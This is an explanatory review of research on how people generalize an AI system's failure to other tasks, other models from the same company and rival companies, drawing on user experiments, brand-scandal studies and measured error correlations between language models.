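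The figure of "about half" may understate how readily people updated. The benchmark comes from what participants said they would believe, so the result means they moved about half as far as their own answers implied. They may have overstated their reactions beforehand rather than reacted too little afterwards. Random error in their answers would also lower the measured rate. Some answers failed basic checks, for example by implying that a right answer from the AI would lower the person's estimate. The strictest analysis dropped these and kept 3,430 updates. Looser rules kept up to 6,560 and gave rates of 47 to 49 percent, but they don't remove the possible overstatement or the random error.

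### From estimates to delegation

The odds that participants let the assistant answer for them were about 21 percent higher when their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14 percent lower when their confidence in themselves was 10 points higher. The link between estimates and delegation was strongest for grammar and weakest for the picture questions, which people delegated more often anyway.

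These figures imply that carry-over had a small effect on use. For someone with a 50 percent chance of delegating, an estimate 5 points higher would raise that chance to about 52 percent. Even this small increase assumes that estimates cause delegation. The researchers did not assign estimates at random, and people who enjoy using AI may both rate it highly and use it more.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, cites the finding as a sign that early interactions disproportionately shape later delegation. That goes beyond the finding, because Biswas and colleagues tested only the step from one task to the next, not whether early experience counts for more than recent experience. The students' five tasks also differed in privacy, stakes and how easily a mistake could be undone, which may matter as much as expected accuracy when people delegate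 to agents. A student might think an agent is equally good at collecting course readings and emailing a professor, but only let it collect the readings.

### Confident mistakes about mathematics or trivia

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured carry-over with bets instead of ratings. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so participants could not know or look up the answers.

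In the main version, everyone first saw ten questions on which the AI's confidence was a useful guide. One group then saw five wrong answers in a row, each given with at least 70 percent confidence, followed by 45 ordinary questions. Over the last 20 questions, this group still bet an average of 5.3 cents, while people who had seen no such mistakes bet 6.8 cents. The group's bets did not appear to recover, although they got slightly better at judging when the AI was right. The game took about seven minutes on average, and nobody knows whether the doubt would have lasted until the next day.

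In another version, 62 people answered a mixture of mathematics and trivia questions. The confident mistakes were all in mathematics for half of them and all in trivia for the other half. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type of question with the mistakes and by 0.53 cents on the other type, a transfer ratio of about 0.56. Both falls were statistically significant.

This result may reflect distrust of the AI's confidence percentage rather than a lower opinion of the AI that spread from one subject to another. People bet on their own decision, so anyone sure that the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. Lower bets therefore mean that people felt less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. They had little to go on except the confidence percentage, which had just misled them, and the same kind of percentage appeared beside both types of question. In the pasteurization plant experiments,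 distrust likewise spread between functions of a single component. An experiment without a confidence display would show how much of the effect depends on it.

### Two crops and an AI that was good at one

*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) randomly assigned 611 participants to AI systems with different strengths, so differences in how trusting people are can't explain the results. Participants played farmers forecasting how much water two invented crops needed. One crop was fairly easy to forecast because they were given a hint, and the other was hard. They studied the AI's record on each crop over 20 simulated rounds, then made ten practice forecasts with feedback. In ten paid rounds, they chose for each crop whether to use their own forecast or the AI's.

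The AI's forecasts for the easy crop were equally good whether or not it made large errors on the hard one, but participants delegated the easy crop to the AI in only 35 percent of cases when it was bad at the hard crop, compared with 46 percent when it was good at both. In a second setting, where the crops' water needs were usually predictable but occasionally changed sharply, the figures were 41 and 52 percent. This is the clearest evidence that errors on one task can reduce use of an AI on another, even when people can see a separate record for each.

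Participants may have carried over something other than an estimate of accuracy, though. In the second setting, the AI's errors on the hard crop did not significantly change how accurate people thought it was on the easy crop. People still delegated the easy crop to the AI less, and they rated the AI as a whole as less reliable and less trustworthy.

Errors on the easy crop had the opposite effect, leading people to delegate the hard crop more often. A running estimate predicts that they would delegate it less. Human projection predicts an even larger drop, since an AI that fails at something easy should do even worse at something hard. Perhaps participants took the AI for a specialist in the hard crop. Its good record on the hard crop may also have looked better next to its bad record on the easy one, but the same contrast should have made people delegate the easy crop more after errors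 on the hard crop, and they delegated it less.

### Bilingual writers with a real language model

The experiments described so far used scripted or simulated systems. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) used a real one, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The study asked 32 bilingual people in writing-related jobs to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. Tests had shown that the model followed instructions better in English than in Spanish. Half the writers began with English and half with Spanish.

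Writers who began with English used the model's drafting feature 28 times in total for their English advertisements. Those who began with Spanish used it only 10 times for their English advertisements, although the model was the same. Biswas and colleagues conclude that experience with the weaker Spanish assistant made people less willing to use the English one.

The figures also fit simpler explanations. Writers who began with English used the drafting feature more than the other group did in both languages. With only 16 people in each group, a few keen users placed in the English-first group by chance could produce this difference. People may also keep doing whatever they did in the first task. The experiment makes carry-over between languages plausible, but confirming it would take a larger experiment that also measures how much each writer used such tools beforehand.

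### Flat or graded carry-over

If people carry one estimate from task to task, the transfer ratio should be about the same for any two tasks. If they judge AI as they would a person, the ratio should be higher for tasks that seem related and depend on how hard each task seems. An experiment with only one pair of tasks can't distinguish these views, because even under the first, the ratio doesn't have to be 1. The ratio of 0.56 between mathematics and trivia is compatible with either.

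Biswas and colleagues could have compared several pairs of tasks in the three-task experiment, but they estimated one average carry-over for all of them. They also note that many participants may have found grammar more manageable than the other tasks. If so, the assistant failed most often at a task they found easy, and human projection would also predict lower expectations afterwards.

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested whether people carry their estimate of an AI from easy items to hard ones. Their 300 participants saw an AI identify familiar shapes and animals, which they could check, and unfamiliar ones, which they could not. When the AI began to get familiar items wrong, people also agreed with it less on the unfamiliar ones. Both views predict this result, because nobody told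 participants which answers were right and the familiar items were the only evidence they had.

The most direct comparison comes from a study of robots. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), 32 people watched a household robot pick up objects or move around a room, and a simulated self-driving car park or handle traffic. Each person saw two demonstrations of one kind of task, which either both succeeded or both failed. Before and after the demonstrations, they rated how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks.

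Trust changed more for the kind of task participants had watched than for the other kind, which is evidence against the view that people carry one estimate unchanged from task to task. But trust also changed for the other kind, so participants did not keep the two completely separate. After successes, trust carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. After failures, distrust seemed to carry over more to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant. Participants had sorted all the tasks by kind and difficulty before they began, which may have encouraged them to treat the groups differently.

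Soh and colleagues also built a mathematical model of graded carry-over, which gives each pair of tasks a similarity between 0 and 1. After the first result, the model multiplies the change in expectations for the observed task by this similarity to get the change for another task. For example, if picking up a can has a similarity of 0.8 to picking up a bottle and 0.2 to crossing a room, dropping the can lowers expectations four times as much for the bottle as for the room. The similarity is therefore the transfer ratio, measured on the model's internal scale before the model converts expectations into probabilities. Flat carry-over would give every pair of tasks the same similarity. This model and two related ones predicted people's ratings better than older models that gave the robot a single trust score.

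The table compares the two views with the results that can tell them apart, including those of Dreyfuss and Raux on mathematics problems.

| Comparison | Flat carry-over predicts | Graded carry-over predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar and dissimilar tasks | Equal changes | Larger change for similar tasks | Larger for similar tasks (Soh and colleagues) |
| Failing an easy or a hard problem, then a hard problem | Equal drops | Larger drop after failing the easy one | Larger after failing the easy one (Dreyfuss and Raux) |
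| Errors on an easy task, then a hard task | Less use | Much less use | More use (Erlei and colleagues) |

The first two results support a graded carry-over, and the third contradicts both views. The language-model experiments by Vafa and colleagues also support a graded carry-over, since people's expectations changed much more often for some pairs of questions than for others.

People seem to form a general impression of a machine, but it depends heavily on what they have just seen the machine do. In the robot study, participants' general trust in the machine had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in it on tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the ones they had watched. For tasks of the other kind, the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6. So when users say they no longer trust a chatbot after watching it fail at grammar, they may mostly mean that they no longer trust its grammar.

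## The view that trust attaches to the company or product

On this view, people treat a model's failure as evidence about the company that made it, and expect less of whatever else the company sells. Someone deciding whether to try a company's newest model has no experience with it, but usually knows who made it. Judging by the maker is partly reasonable, because the company trained the failed model, tested it and decided it was ready, and will make the same kinds of decisions about the next one. The company's name also stays in use longer than its models. A user who had a bad experience with GPT-Live-1 may never use that model again, but will keep seeing the names ChatGPT and OpenAI.

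The view predicts a high transfer ratio between products from one company and a low ratio between companies. It also predicts that distrust can spread between products that are clearly separate systems and have little in common except their maker. For example, a person who stopped trusting ChatGPT's voice mode might avoid OpenAI's programming tools. Most of the evidence comes from research on cars, restaurants and other consumer brands, and it suggests that doubt often spreads beyond the company that failed.

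### When a scandal reaches other brands

*When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports the best-known experiments on this question. The three experiments examine when a scandal at one brand lowers people's opinion of the product category and of competing brands. According to *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (Arway, 2019), opinions of the category fell when the brand was a typical member of it. The explanation is that for a scandal to spread, it has to bring the other brands to mind, and people have to think it reveals something about them. Contaminated beef at a leading hamburger chain meets both conditions, because people think of that chain when they think of fast food, and its competitors also sell beef.

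Car recalls follow a similar pattern. The American Marketing Association's *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017) summarizes a study by Borah and Tellis of online comments about recalled cars. Complaints about one car were most likely to hurt others when the brand was dominant, the brands came from the same country, or the cars shared a nameplate. A 1 percent increase in concerns about a rival cost a carmaker an estimated $3.8 million a month in sales.

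If chatbots work the same way, the damage a failure does to trust in other chatbots should depend on which chatbot failed. ChatGPT is the chatbot most people think of first, and they associate invented facts with chatbots in general. A fact invented by ChatGPT should therefore damage trust in its competitors more than one invented by a little-known chatbot would damage trust in ChatGPT. An experiment that used only ChatGPT's failures would then overestimate how much AI failures usually damage trust in competitors.

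A scandal can also help competitors. In 2017, many customers thought Uber was undermining a protest strike by New York taxi drivers, and some deleted its app and switched to Lyft. *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover* (Chang and Rim, 2026) cites research by Naumovska and Lavie, who found that the more two companies' markets overlapped, the more one's crisis harmed the other, but that beyond a certain point the other company began to benefit. People are most likely to suspect a close competitor of the same problem, but dissatisfied customers are also most likely to switch to it.

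Competitors can influence which of these happens. Arway reports that when Roehm and Tybout prompted people to think about how Nike and Reebok differed, they thought Reebok was less likely to be involved in a scandal like Nike's. But a competitor's denial backfired if people had not already begun to suspect the competitor, presumably because the denial gave them the idea.

### The Volkswagen emissions scandal

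In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the Volkswagen Group of selling about 500,000 diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, used the scandal to measure how much one company's misconduct costs others. They compared American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the German makes outside the Volkswagen Group, with sales of non-German makes. The two sets of sales had followed similar trends before the scandal, but afterwards the German makes' annual sales growth fell by 9.2 percentage points relative to the others'.

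That figure combines two opposite effects. Some buyers thought less of all German cars, while others turned away from Volkswagen and bought a BMW instead. To separate the two, the researchers built a model in which each household chooses the car it values most, given its price and features, or buys none. They allowed the value people placed on Volkswagen Group cars, other German cars and diesel cars to change after the scandal. Surveys in which buyers named their second choice helped them estimate what Volkswagen's lost customers would buy instead. They then applied the estimated changes in value to the 2014 car market to calculate how sales of the other German makes would have changed.

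| Reason for the change | Vehicles a year | Share of 2014 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers valued other German makes less | −244,607 | −34.6% |
| Buyers left Volkswagen for other German makes | +77,342 | +11.0% |
| Buyers' taste for diesel changed | +1,300 | +0.2% |
| Total | −165,965 | −23.5% |

The model implies that buyers valued Volkswagen Group cars $3,057 less on average and other German cars $2,057 less, a transfer ratio of about 0.67. The loss for the other German makes is large, given that nobody had accused them of wrongdoing, but the estimate is imprecise. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant in a second version of the model, which summarized each car's features differently, but the ratio there was about 1.06.

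The total loss of 23.5 percent is also more than twice the 9.2-point fall in the simpler comparison, although both include the customers who left Volkswagen. The model's adjustment for changes in prices and features may explain some of the gap. Still, the evidence that other German makers lost sales is much stronger than the evidence that damage to their reputation reduced their sales by a third.

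Bachmann and colleagues think buyers grouped the companies by nationality because the companies had encouraged them to. German carmakers had long advertised "German engineering", and in September 2015 American newspapers and magazines used the phrase about five times as often as in the preceding months. Growth fell by almost as much, 8.4 points, when the researchers counted only non-diesel cars, so a dislike of diesel doesn't explain the losses.

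The study shows that German makers suffered more than others, but some doubt may still have spread to the whole industry. The non-German makes were the comparison group, so a loss of trust that reduced everyone's sales equally would not appear in the results.

What buyers believed about BMW and Mercedes-Benz is also unclear. Google searches for the two did not rise noticeably after the scandal. The share of tweets about the other German makes that were positive fell by 3.5 percentage points, from about 12 percent in August, while the negative share hardly changed. For Volkswagen, negative tweets had risen sharply. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that people did not suspect the other companies of cheating but thought less of them by association. However, some buyers could have suspected those companies and switched to a non-German make, such as Lexus, without searching or tweeting about them.

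AI companies might share a reputation in the same way if users group them by country. But Volkswagen deceived regulators on purpose, and a chatbot's wrong answer gives people less reason to doubt anyone's honesty, so the size of the Volkswagen effect is a poor guide to how much an ordinary AI mistake would hurt a competitor.

The study also suggests that user numbers are an imperfect measure of trust in AI companies, because a company can gain customers from a rival's failure even as its own reputation falls. If many people left ChatGPT for Anthropic's Claude after a widely reported ChatGPT mistake, they might trust both less and still prefer Claude.

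### Blaming one company or its whole industry

Investors seem to group companies by industry more than by country. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, studied 84 cases from 2004 in which an American company had to correct its accounts because of irregularities. They predicted that uninvolved companies in the same industry would lose more market value than companies elsewhere, and results from 725 companies broadly supported their predictions. They argue that investors think in terms of industries partly because journalists and academic researchers compare companies that way, as do companies in their own annual reports. They also expected the damage to spread less when the company had fired someone over the misconduct, since investors could then blame a person instead of a common practice.

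Chang and Rim tested whether the perceived cause of a company's failure determines how far people generalize it to other companies. Their 209 participants read about BrightMingle, an invented company that had claimed 32 percent efficiency for solar panels that achieved 13 percent. One group read only this story. A second group first read that BrightMingle had made similar false claims before, and a third first read that such claims were common in the industry. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely other solar companies were to have the same problem.

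Compared with people who read only the main story, those who knew about BrightMingle's history rated the problem about half a point less likely at other companies. Those who had read that the problem was common rated it about half a point more likely. The researchers attribute both differences to whether people thought the cause was specific to BrightMingle or typical of the industry. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment about a failure of competence rather than honesty, which makes the finding more relevant to AI mistakes.

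The third group's higher ratings are unsurprising because the researchers had told them about other companies. The second group's lower ratings are more informative because that group had learned only about BrightMingle. But all the participants read about a failure, so the experiment can't show how much the failure itself lowered trust in the industry.

If AI users reason like this, they could blame the company for some failures and all AI for others. Users who have heard for years that chatbots make things up may treat an invented quotation as a problem with AI. They may be more likely to blame the company if its chatbot keeps failing in a way that others don't. Each new failure by a company with a long record of them would then harm its competitors less, even as the company's own reputation got worse.

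### Self-driving cars after the crashes of 2018

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Days later, a Tesla driver named Walter Huang died in California when his car hit a highway barrier with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports polls by AAA, the American motoring association. The share of US drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in December 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, a few weeks after the crashes. Among millennials, it rose from 49 to 64 percent.

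Tesla, one of the two companies, came first in a survey of trust taken after both crashes, although these polls, taken alone, suggest that the two companies' failures counted against every self-driving car. *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?*, by Morris, describes the survey, in which the car-shopping site Autolist asked 1,326 people which company they most trusted to bring a self-driving car to market. Tesla was chosen by 32 percent, Toyota by 15 percent and Uber by 6 percent. Fewer than 1 percent chose Waymo, Google's sister company, and 27 percent trusted no company.

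The two results are compatible because AAA asked how people felt about the technology, while Autolist asked them to pick a favorite. Suppose 60 percent of people trusted Tesla's self-driving technology before the crashes and 50 percent trusted Toyota's. If both figures fell by 10 points, fear of self-driving cars would rise, but Tesla would still come first. Someone can also be too afraid to ride in any self-driving car and still name Tesla as the company most likely to build a good one.

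Tesla's first place is not evidence that its reputation survived the crash, because Autolist's figures include no earlier survey for comparison. Tesla's lead could have been larger before. Morris suggests that Tesla may have won because it was the most familiar name in the field, and that Waymo did badly because the survey didn't mention its connection with Google. People are unlikely to trust a company they have never heard of, even if its safety record is good.

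The AAA polls are also weak evidence that the crashes caused the increase in fear. Opinion probably did change, because if both polls had about 1,000 respondents, as the April one did, chance differences between samples would rarely exceed 4 points. But the share of frightened drivers had fallen from 78 percent in early 2017 to 15 points lower by December, so opinion can move that far without a crash like Uber's. Fear after the crashes was still lower than a year earlier. The polls also had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news. And because the crashes happened so close together, the polls can't show whether Uber's failure made people doubt Tesla or the reverse.

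Both surveys also measured opinion in 2018, when very few Americans had ridden in a driverless car. People who now use driverless taxis regularly can weigh news of one company's crash against their own experience of another company's cars. Their reactions could be quite different, so the 2018 figures are not reliable evidence of current trust in Waymo or Tesla.

There is better evidence that a company's reputation affects what people expect of products they haven't tried. In The Conversation, marketing researchers described three studies from early 2021 with 1,157 American respondents. In one, 575 people read that Toyota ranked either second or sixth in an invented list of innovative car brands. Those who read that it ranked second thought a driverless Toyota would be less risky and were more willing to buy one. Everyone was judging the same company, and the ranking did not concern the driverless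 car itself, so the difference must have come from Toyota's reputation.

In another study, Tesla's brand lowered perceived risk four times as much as Ford's did. None of the three studies involved a failure, so they show that a good reputation carries over to a new product, but not how much of that reputation a crash would destroy.

### Chatbots that name the wrong maker

If people base their trust on the company, it matters whether they know which company made the model they are using, and the model itself may not tell them correctly. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "identity confusion" for cases in which a language model gives false information about what it is, who made it or what it can do. For example, Google's Gemini-Pro had identified itself in Chinese as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Spark, from the Chinese company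 iFlytek, had appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. A user who believed Spark would have blamed OpenAI for iFlytek's mistakes.

Li and colleagues asked 27 models about their identity. Seven gave confused answers, and Spark was no longer among them. Those models are now old, but the problem persists. In the "seventeen" conversation of September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode wrongly named GPT-6 as its model.

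The researchers also surveyed 208 people who used language models, about half of them in Asia and nearly two-thirds aged 18 to 30. Participants read about examples of identity confusion and then chose the statement that best described their reaction:

| Reaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Disappointed with the company that developed the model | 49.0% |
| No change in attitude | 29.3% |
| Disappointed with AI in general | 19.7% |
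| Other | 1.9% |

More than twice as many people blamed the company as blamed AI in general, which fits the view that trust attaches to the maker. But the responses add up to the number of participants, so each person apparently gave only one. Someone who was disappointed with both the company and AI would have had to choose. The 19.7 percent may understate how many people thought less of AI in general. The survey also did not ask about competitors, so it can't provide a transfer ratio.

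The type of failure probably pushed people towards blaming the company as well. A model that claims another company's name raises the question of who built it, and 30 percent of respondents thought the model might have plagiarized others, which would be the company's doing. An arithmetic mistake wouldn't raise that suspicion, so far fewer people might blame the developer for it.

Li and colleagues did ask about an arithmetic mistake, but only about its effect on use. After reading that a model had said 3.11 was greater than 3.8, people were willing to keep using it for 14 percent fewer of their usual purposes. The drop was 35 to 41 percent for the different kinds of identity confusion. The effect of the arithmetic mistake also depended on the task. The number of people willing to use the model fell by 40 percent for education and by 1 percent for creative writing. So even if a mistake makes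 people less willing to use a product, it doesn't necessarily do so for every task.

Participants were responding to imagined situations, and some of their answers are hard to interpret as trust. For example, 31 percent more people said they would use a model for entertainment after reading that it had exaggerated its abilities, perhaps because they found this funny. The paper also gives two figures, 86 and 120, for how many participants used language models for writing, so small differences in its results deserve little weight.

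The number of language models that survey participants had used may matter more for generalization than their answers to the question about disappointment. About 28 percent had used only one. Someone who has used only ChatGPT can't tell from experience whether a fault belongs to one model, to OpenAI's products or to chatbots in general. They may say they have lost trust in "AI" when they mean ChatGPT, or the reverse. People who use several companies' products can compare them, so they should find it easier to hold a failure against one company.

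### Telling distrust of a company from distrust of a model

Researchers could test whether users blame the company by showing everyone the same wrong answer and varying only the company named beside it. Participants would then rate that model, another model from the same company and a competitor's model. A comparison group would rate all three after seeing a correct answer. If trust attaches to the company, the transfer ratio should be clearly higher for the company's other model than for the competitor's. The brand experiment by Longoni and colleagues can't settle this question because most participants pictured human employees behind the brand.

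A study would also need to distinguish distrust of a company from distrust of its product. For example, OpenAI could release a new model as part of ChatGPT or under an unfamiliar name. Distrust attaches to the product if people distrust the model only when it is called ChatGPT, and to the company if they distrust it under either name once they learn that OpenAI made it.

Companies sometimes build products on each other's models, so a further version could tell some participants that the competitor's chatbot runs on the same model that had just failed. People who care mainly about the company should still trust the competitor more, while people who blame the model should distrust both chatbots about equally.

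## How far a failure should change expectations of other models and tasks

Whether people generalize a failure too far depends on how much one AI's failure reveals about another. Someone who gave up on every chatbot after one bad answer would be right if all chatbots failed at the same things, but if their failures had nothing in common, even a small loss of trust in a competitor would be a mistake. Researchers can use a simple statistical model to calculate a warranted transfer ratio from the similarity between AI systems, then compare it with the ratio people show.

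### A standard for other models

Suppose a model's reliability at some task is the sum of three parts:

reliability = part shared by all AI + part shared within the company + part of its own

All developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text, which could produce the part of a model's tendency to fail that is shared across companies. A company's own data and testing could produce the part shared by its models, and the training of one particular model could produce the part specific to that model. A user doesn't know how large each part is, and the variance of each part measures that uncertainty.

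After a failure, the user can't tell which part was to blame, so the best guess spreads the blame in proportion to the variances. A rival company's model has only the first part in common with the model that failed, while a sibling model from the same company also has the second. The warranted transfer ratios are therefore:

ratio for a rival = shared variance ÷ (shared + company + own variance)

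ratio for a sibling = (shared + company variance) ÷ (shared + company + own variance)

If the variances are, for example, 1, 1 and 2, the ratio is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 for a rival and 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 for a sibling.

How much trust the failing model should lose also depends on how much luck affects its answers, because even a reliable model sometimes gives bad ones. Suppose luck adds a sampling variance of 4 to each observation. The user's estimate for the failing model should then move by 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or half, of the gap between the result and what the user expected. The estimate for a sibling should move by 2 ÷ 8, or a quarter, of that gap, and for a rival by 1 ÷ 8, or an eighth.

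For example, suppose one unit is 10 percentage points and each observation is a five-question test. Luck typically shifts the score on such a short test by about 20 points, or two units, which matches a variance of 4. A user who expects 80 percent sees the model get two questions right, 40 points below what they expected.

| Model | Share of the surprise | Change | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
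| The one that failed | 1/2 | −20 points | 60% |
| A sibling | 1/4 | −10 points | 70% |
| A rival's | 1/8 | −5 points | 75% |

A longer test would justify larger changes to both estimates, but the rival's should still change a quarter as much as the failing model's. With 20 questions, the sampling variance falls to 1, so the failing model's estimate should move by four-fifths of the surprise and the rival's by one-fifth. This arithmetic is only approximate for scores close to 0 or 100 percent.

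The ratio also depends on what the user already knows. Suppose the user has watched the rival's model take nine of the five-question tests before the first model fails. Those results reduce the two models' shared uncertainty from 1 to 0.1, while the total for the failing model stays close to 4. The warranted ratio drops from 0.25 to about 0.03. A reaction that is reasonable for a newcomer can therefore be excessive for someone who uses both chatbots every week. Participants in the experiments on government algorithms had no track record for the second algorithm, so they had reason to rely heavily on what they had read about the first.

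### The same standard for other tasks

For a single model, reliability at a task can be split into a general part, which affects everything the model does, and a part specific to that task. The warranted transfer ratio from one task to another is then:

ratio for another task = general variance ÷ (general + task-specific variance)

If the task-specific variance is twice the general variance, the ratio is one-third, and the carry-over of 3 to 4 points in 10 that Biswas and colleagues observed is about right. Their rational benchmark, starting afresh with each task, is correct only if the general variance is zero, which would mean that an assistant's accuracy on one task is unrelated to its accuracy on any other.

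A failure should usually lower expectations least for a rival's model on a different task. If similarity between models and similarity between tasks act independently, their ratios multiply to about 0.08 (0.25 × 0.33). In the five-question test example, expectations of the failing model fell by 20 points, so expectations of a rival's model on another task should fall by less than 2 points.

The warranted ratio can be negative. Suppose a user knows from published tests that a model averages 70 percent across five kinds of task, then learns that it scores 50 percent on one of them. The other four must average 75 percent, so the user should now expect better results on those tasks. This may help explain why participants in the crop experiment by Erlei and colleagues delegated the hard crop more often after the AI failed at the easy one. But nobody had told them the AI's average, so they would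 have had to assume one.

### How often different companies' models make the same errors

The variances in these examples are invented, but researchers have measured how often real models fail together. The usual measure is the correlation between two models' errors across a set of questions. It is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always fail on the same questions. When the models are equally accurate, this correlation equals the warranted transfer ratio for a single question.

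*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Six leading models were right 89 percent of the time on average, and the errors of those from different companies had a correlation of 0.42. If two such models are each right 89 percent of the time, learning that one got a question wrong should lower the estimated chance that the other got it right from 89 to about 52 percent. This 37-point drop is 0.42 times the 89-point drop for the model known to be wrong, which matches the correlation.

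Three other studies from 2026 used different tasks and measured the size of errors, not just whether an answer was wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* compared how far leading models' answers deviated on each question.

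| Study | Models compared | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
| | Gemini models with each other | 0.40 |
| | Leading models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download | 0.07 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Different small models | 0.59 |
| | The same small model, asked again | 0.91 |
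| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 |
| | Eight other models | 0.90 |

The small-model study comes closest to measuring the ratio in the three-part model because it also measures how consistent each model is with itself. A model's repeated answers to one question differ by chance, so the correlation for the same model is 0.91 rather than 1. Dividing 0.59 by 0.91 corrects for this and gives a ratio of about 0.65 for another model on the same question. The same calculation gives 0.50 to 0.66 for the study's other three data sets. These ratios are well above the illustrative 0.25, although some of the shared error may come from badly written questions or mistakes in the answer key.

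Much of the correlation exists because some questions are hard for every model. When a model fails a question that a user thought was easy for AI, the user learns that it may be hard for other models too, but they learn much less about other models if they already knew that chatbots struggle with such questions. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the correlation, however. In the study of response drift, the correlation among the eight similar models was still 0.84 after adjusting for how badly models did on each question overall.

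The figures in the table range from 0.07 to 0.90, so no single ratio applies to all AI. The low figure for leading and open-weight models may partly reflect a difference in accuracy, since two models can't fail on exactly the same questions if one fails much more often. But the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers in the drift study, were almost unrelated. How much models have in common also depends on the task. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts for several qualities. One common pattern accounted for 60 percent of the variation in their scores on average, but 85 percent for sentiment (how positive or negative a text is).

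AI models may well fail together more than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares its average correlation of 0.77 between models with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the models are now old. If people generalize more from an AI's mistake than from a person's because they see AIs as more alike, they may be right to do so for language models. This doesn't show that the participants who read about benefit calculations were right, because those algorithms were not language models and could have worked in completely different ways.

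### How little the company adds

In the illustrative example, a failure counted twice as much against another model from the same company as against a competitor's model. The measured difference is much smaller. Among the judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Gemini models made errors no more alike than those of models from different companies. In the study of small models, pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

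*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Random guessing would give 33 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed only 2 to 7 percentage points more than others with similar accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them.

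These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not transfer ratios. Two models might always pick the same wrong option when both are wrong, yet rarely be wrong on the same question. In the comparison with 349 models, sharing an underlying design added another 8 points, separately from the effect of sharing a company. Models from one company often share a design, so the full difference between same-company and different-company pairs may be larger than the company figure alone.

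Models from rival companies can also be closely connected. On one of the leaderboards, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A user who saw the Google model fail would have had good reason to doubt Writer's model, but no way of knowing that they should.

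If models from the same company are only slightly more likely to share errors than models from different companies, people are mistaken to hold a wrong answer mainly against the company. They should lower their expectations of a competitor's model on the same question almost as much as their expectations of the company's other models. This applies to errors on test questions, the only failures these studies measured. A company's decisions probably matter more for how it handles private data or how carefully it checks a product before release.

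### Failures that every model shares, and failures only some share

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs of models would predict only about 2.3 percent, so there seems to be a small set of problems that every model fails. With only 17 cases, the true share could be from 3 to 8 percent, and some of the 17 may have wrong official answers.

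In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), one model's mistake was a reason to doubt a second model's answer, but hardly ever meant that every model was wrong. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

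Failures in computer programs are also partly shared across models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models often failed on the same inputs, though programs from the same model did so more often. Combining several models by majority vote helped less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

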